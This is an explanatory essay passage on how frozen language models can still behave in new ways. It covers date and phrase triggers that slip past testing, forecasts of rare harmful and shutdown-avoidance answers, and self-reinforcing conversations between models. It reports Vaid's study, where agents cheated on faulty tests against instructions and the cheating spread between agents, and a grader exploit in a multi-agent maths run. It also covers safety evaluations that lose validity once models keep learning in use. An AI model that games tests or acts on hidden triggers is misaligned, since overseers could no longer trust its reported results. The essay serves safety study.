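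A program that learned to play Atari games illustrates their point. An older method, Q-learning, keeps a table of the expected future score of each action in each situation. In 2013 researchers replaced the table with a network, which could also estimate scores for situations the program had never seen. On this view, the network only fills the gaps in a table, so a dangerous agent is more likely to be built from such parts than to form by itself inside a network.

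Critics reply that almost everything a computer does is a function. A chess engine that searches millions of positions is a function from positions to moves, and so is a program that empties bank accounts a function of its inputs. They add that a network may well look ahead internally, since that helps it choose good moves. A curve through a scatter of points is also a poor analogy for a transformer, because its attention heads route information differently for each input.

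As the critics say, the argument doesn't show that a network is harmless. But fixed weights always give the same probabilities for the same input, so anything new a frozen model does must come from a new input, the random choice among possible outputs, or a change in the program around the model.

### Inputs nobody has tried

Suppose the amber-light model receives the date along with its view of the road, and the function it has learned makes the car brake at amber lights through 2026 and accelerate from 1 January 2027. The car's behaviour will change on that date even though the weights stay the same, and a tester who always enters the correct date can't discover this beforehand. Chat programs often put the current date into the model's input, so part of that input is new every day.

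Narrow fine-tuning can accidentally train a model to respond to a cue, as it did in the work on archaic bird names and inductive backdoors. Testers can enter false dates, but they can only test for cues they have thought of. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and any of them might change the model's behavior only when combined with a particular request.

### Rare answers to ordinary questions

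A program that picks among answers at random can also give a new answer to an old question. If a behaviour has probability *p* in each answer, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* answers is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−*pn*)

At one in a million, a million answers give a 63 per cent chance of seeing it, and three million give 95 per cent.

Finding no bad behaviour in 1,000 answers does not rule out a low rate of it. By the same formula, a model that behaves badly in 0.3 per cent of its answers has about a 5 per cent chance of passing such a test. Over a million answers, it would give about 3,000 bad ones.

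Two different models can also have the same overall rate of one bad answer in a million. One gives the bad answer about once in every million tries, whatever the question, and the other gives it every time, but only to one question in a million. A tester who asks ten questions 100,000 times each has a 63 per cent chance of catching the first model but only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching the second, because the ten questions would have to include one that triggers the bad answer.

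Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences between questions to predict failures before they happen:

1. Collect a few hundred questions of the kind the model will receive.
2. Estimate the probability of the bad behaviour for each question, even where the model has never shown it. For one specific answer, the model's own output probabilities are enough.
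3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit the trend in how the highest one rises as the number of questions grows.
4. Extend that trend to the number of questions expected in use.

Write the highest probability among *n* questions as 10⁻ᵏ. The method assumes that *k* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold, which the statistics of extreme values make plausible. Here is an invented example with a factor of 0.75:

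| Questions asked | *k* | Highest probability of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 2024 versions of Claude. They used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, the average error was much larger, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the questions.

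They also gave the model 100,000 different job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no job description in the small sample had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

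The total risk can be high even when each question carries little risk. If 100,000 questions each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is again 63 per cent.

The forecasts assume that the questions users ask come from the same distribution as the test questions. The researchers checked the forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, and users who want a harmful answer will change their questions until something works. So the method can forecast the effect of asking more questions of the same kind, but not the effect of asking new kinds of questions.

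### A fixed rule that learns

New input can do more than trigger an existing response. For example, one rule for predicting tosses of a coin that may be bent gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2) after *h* heads in *n* tosses. That is 50 per cent before the first toss and 91 per cent after nine heads in a row. The rule never changes, but its predictions improve because its input includes the past tosses.

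In-context learning works the same way. A user can explain the rules of an invented card game, and a language model can then play it without any change to its weights. The induction heads described in the last section are a simple case, since they continue patterns that appeared earlier in the same text.

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tested whether an imitator can learn a whole method of learning. They had an ordinary reinforcement learning program practise many separate tasks from scratch and saved its complete history on each one, including its early mistakes. They then trained a transformer, with the usual log loss, to predict the program's next action from a long stretch of that history. To predict well, the transformer had to anticipate how the program would improve.

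One task was to find a hidden goal in a dark room of 9 by 9 squares. The player could observe its own position, received a point for reaching the goal, and went back to the middle every 20 steps. With its weights frozen, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next in rooms where it had to find the goal by trial and error.

In another task, the player had 100 tries on a machine with ten levers. The odd-numbered levers were usually the good ones in training, and the even-numbered ones in the test. The transformer still learned which levers were good. A second transformer, trained only on expert play with no examples of learning, did badly with both arrangements. An imitator's ability to handle new situations therefore depends on whether its examples show people (or programs) coping with new situations.

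These tasks are very easy, though. A LessWrong post, *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*, points out that the model can learn only from the last few attempts, because earlier ones no longer fit in its input. A few attempts are enough in the dark room, where a single success reveals the goal's location, but they would be far too few in a large world where much depends on chance.

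Another reason for doubt is that Centaur adapted poorly when it played the slot machines and took the card-sorting test on its own, even though its training data include many records of people learning from feedback.

### When outputs become inputs

When a model is in use, its output becomes part of its later input. Errors can compound as a result, but this feedback can also change the model's behavior a great deal without any single step that looks like a mistake.

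Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and told them, more or less, to do as they liked. In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages standing for silence. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic calls this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reports that it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way.

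*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions the possible explanation that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm. If every message were 10 per cent more effusive than the one before, the conversation would be about twice as effusive after 7 turns and 17 times as effusive after 30. This fits another of Anthropic's observations. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, when they had discussed philosophy and exchanged thanks but had not reached the silence and the spirals.

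Claude also drifted into the same state in automated safety tests, where it had a task or a role to play. This happened within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of cases, and a tester who stopped after ten turns would probably have missed it.

In the experiments of *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached this kind of ending in the first half of the conversation and stayed there, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. Ko and Geiping had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns and found that each model, when talking to itself, ended in a characteristic style whatever the topic. When two different models talked, some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku led others to adopt its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

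So this sort of new behaviour is partly predictable, provided someone runs the long conversations first. All these models have had post-training, so the results are weak evidence about whether pure imitators would drift in the same way. But few pairs of people would end up exchanging spirals if they talked for half an hour.

#### Cheating that spreads

In groups of agents, one model's output becomes many others' input. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' work, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. These are results from several experiments with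 one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The model had the same weights and the same rule against cheating throughout. Some agents also cheated without a bad example to follow. When the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 single agents with an empty record cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when the instructions didn't mention this.

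Vaid's results suggest that the accepted cheat worked both as permission and as a demonstration of how to pass the test. Agents copied the same code much more often when the record marked it as accepted, which supports the first explanation. But most of them also copied it when the record marked it as rejected, which is easier to explain if they were looking for a method that worked.

Cheating also spread between agents. Vaid put a single cheat into networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, with no work marked as accepted. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three further rounds, but stayed at 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. Cheating spread even faster in a Google DeepMind experiment that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472*. A hundred agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 mathematical problems in about an hour when one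 of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

The effect on Vaid's agents seems to have come only from their input. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a fresh problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Deleting the conversation therefore removed most of the effect, which wouldn't have happened if training had put the habit into the weights.

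Not all of this behaviour was new. The model cheated 7 per cent of the time when alone, so a careful tester would already have known that it could. But the tester couldn't have learned from single agents that the rate would rise to 94 per cent. The same set-up doesn't affect every model in this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid compares the agents to people, who also break rules more often when they see others do so. The comparison is plausible, but the study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people in the same position would have cheated as often.

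### Copying a person's knowledge but not their growth

A frozen model can learn from its input, and many copies can build on each other's work. But some AI safety researchers argue that this couldn't replace the learning a person does over years.

Their example is again an Atari program. Suppose an imitator is trained on the play of a network as that network learns the game Breakout from nothing, over a million rounds of practice, and the imitator's weights are then frozen. The imitator could probably copy how the network played at any stage covered in the training. But to copy the *learning*, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million changes to the network's weights using only its own temporary activity as it reads its input.

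The argument makes an exception for an ideal predictor such as Solomonoff induction, because one of its hypotheses is the Atari program itself, including the code that updates the program's weights. Given enough data, the ideal predictor would predict both how the program plays and how it learns. Training a transformer, however, can only produce functions that a transformer of that size can compute.

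Applied to people, the claim is that a language model can imitate Joe as he is today. It can also imitate Joe after a month of studying an introductory branch of mathematics, because many people have written about that material. But it can't imitate Joe through the years he would spend creating a field that nobody has written about. The researchers say a textbook on the new field wouldn't help much either if the model had to learn all of the field's concepts from its input rather than from training.

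The length of the input is one obstacle. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 8 hours a day, 250 days a year, would read 600 million words in 20 years. An input of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, about one eight-hundredth of that. But the researchers think a longer input wouldn't be enough. No set of notes could let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, because the expert has acquired ways of thinking as well as facts.

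#### Notebooks and databases

A common reply is that an agent can store what it learns in a database and look it up later. If it filled the database with the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet, it would be strange to say it had learned nothing. Sceptics answer that looking things up isn't the kind of learning they mean.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "learning". A frozen model with access to the database can behave in new ways, because its answers depend on what it finds there. But the sceptics' distinction matters for whether the model will keep up with a person who goes on learning. In the notation used earlier, p changes as the person learns, while q changes only as much as the new input allows, so an imitator that matched Joe perfectly in 2026 could be a poor match by 2036.

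A developer who freezes only a model's own weights may not stop the whole system from learning. The circuits of an ordinary computer never change, but it can run any learning program because it keeps the results in memory. Similarly, an agent that can run code could write a learning program, train a second network with it and consult that network. The sceptics could accept this, since the second network's weights would be changing and the change wouldn't come from imitation.

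Other critics expect that developers will only need to fine-tune a model occasionally on its own best reasoning. They may be right, but fine-tuning changes the weights. There is little evidence for or against the narrower claim about frozen weights. Laskin and colleagues showed a frozen imitator learning simple tasks, but nobody has shown one mastering a large new subject entirely from its input. One could test this by writing a long textbook on an invented science, then comparing a model that has the textbook in its input with a copy of the model trained on the textbook.

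### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The most impressive discovery by a group of agents seems at first to count against the sceptics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), agents running on an unreleased model proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

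If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, they did the equivalent of about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each. Much of the progress depended on feeding outputs back as inputs. Nearly 100 agents had first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI gave their solution to other agents as a starting point. Staff also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. The winning group had received such prompts.

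But the weights were not frozen. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August and continued during the effort, which began on 1 September. It moved the agents to a further trained version when one became available. It hasn't published a comparison of the two versions on this problem, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from the shared ideas and how much from the extra training.

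A smaller uncertainty is what the model had learned beforehand. Two mathematicians working on related problems had used OpenAI's products. The company says its researchers and agents saw none of the mathematicians' work before its release. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from their use of the products helped to improve its models.

Even if the weights were frozen, the result would only partly test the sceptics' claim, which is about entirely new fields built up over years without human help. The agents answered a famous question about nineteenth-century equations, and their training data must have contained a great deal about both the question and the equations. People also chose the problem, moved agents between tasks and passed ideas around. The model was probably not a pure imitator either, since OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning.

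The proof does count against a common, looser version of the claim, that a model which doesn't learn while it works can only repeat what people already know. Each agent's weights were fixed between updates, and together the agents found something no person had found. OpenAI could separate the causes by repeating the effort with one fixed version of the model, once with messages between agents and once without.

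### When deployed models keep learning

Developers now usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and then release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if the weights kept changing during use. Its example is a coding assistant that updates itself whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, people would be using a version that nobody had tested. According to the piece, the leading models did not yet learn this way on a large scale as of January 2026.

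An assistant that keeps learning from its users can change its behaviour without anyone attacking it. Suppose it sometimes refuses a request about security flaws, and the user replies that they test systems for a living. Most people who say this are telling the truth, and they are happier when the assistant then helps. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it would gradually refuse less often, including when the user is lying. The same weights store its coding skills and its safety training, so learning one can overwrite the other.

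Changes to the weights are also harder to undo. Someone can delete a harmful document from a model's database, but nobody can reliably remove one harmful habit from the weights without affecting anything else. A developer could go back to an older version, but would lose anything useful the model had learned since.

One proposed safeguard is to limit how much the model may differ from the version that passed its tests. The limit has to apply to the total difference from that version, because small updates can add up. If each day's update changes the probability of any action by at most one percentage point, each update would look harmless, but after 30 days the probability of refusing a dangerous request could have fallen by 30 points. Even a limit on the total difference covers only the inputs on which someone measures it.

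Testing the model repeatedly would help, but if it learns from the tests, it may learn to recognise them. Testers could avoid this by testing a frozen copy, but the copy would go out of date as the original kept learning.

If a model keeps learning, it also matters what it learns from. A model that only imitated new human text could stay close to people as they change, which a frozen imitator can't do. But a model developing a new science by itself has nobody to imitate, so it needs another test of which updates are improvements, such as an experiment or a proof checker. This amounts to training for success. Some of the researchers who doubt frozen learning expect that, with enough of these updates, the influence of human text would fade and the model would pursue success by whatever means worked.

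Others think developers could prevent this by regularly mixing in training on good character. The sceptics reply that such training relies on the meaning of human language. A model that writes "I will be honest" tends to continue honestly because human text usually does, and that connection might weaken as further training moves the weights away from their pretrained values.

Neither side has tested this over nearly enough training. In Binz and colleagues' comparison, reasoning models predicted people's behavior only slightly worse than base models did, which is mildly reassuring. But those reasoning models had a limited amount of this training, and a model that kept learning in use might go through years of it.
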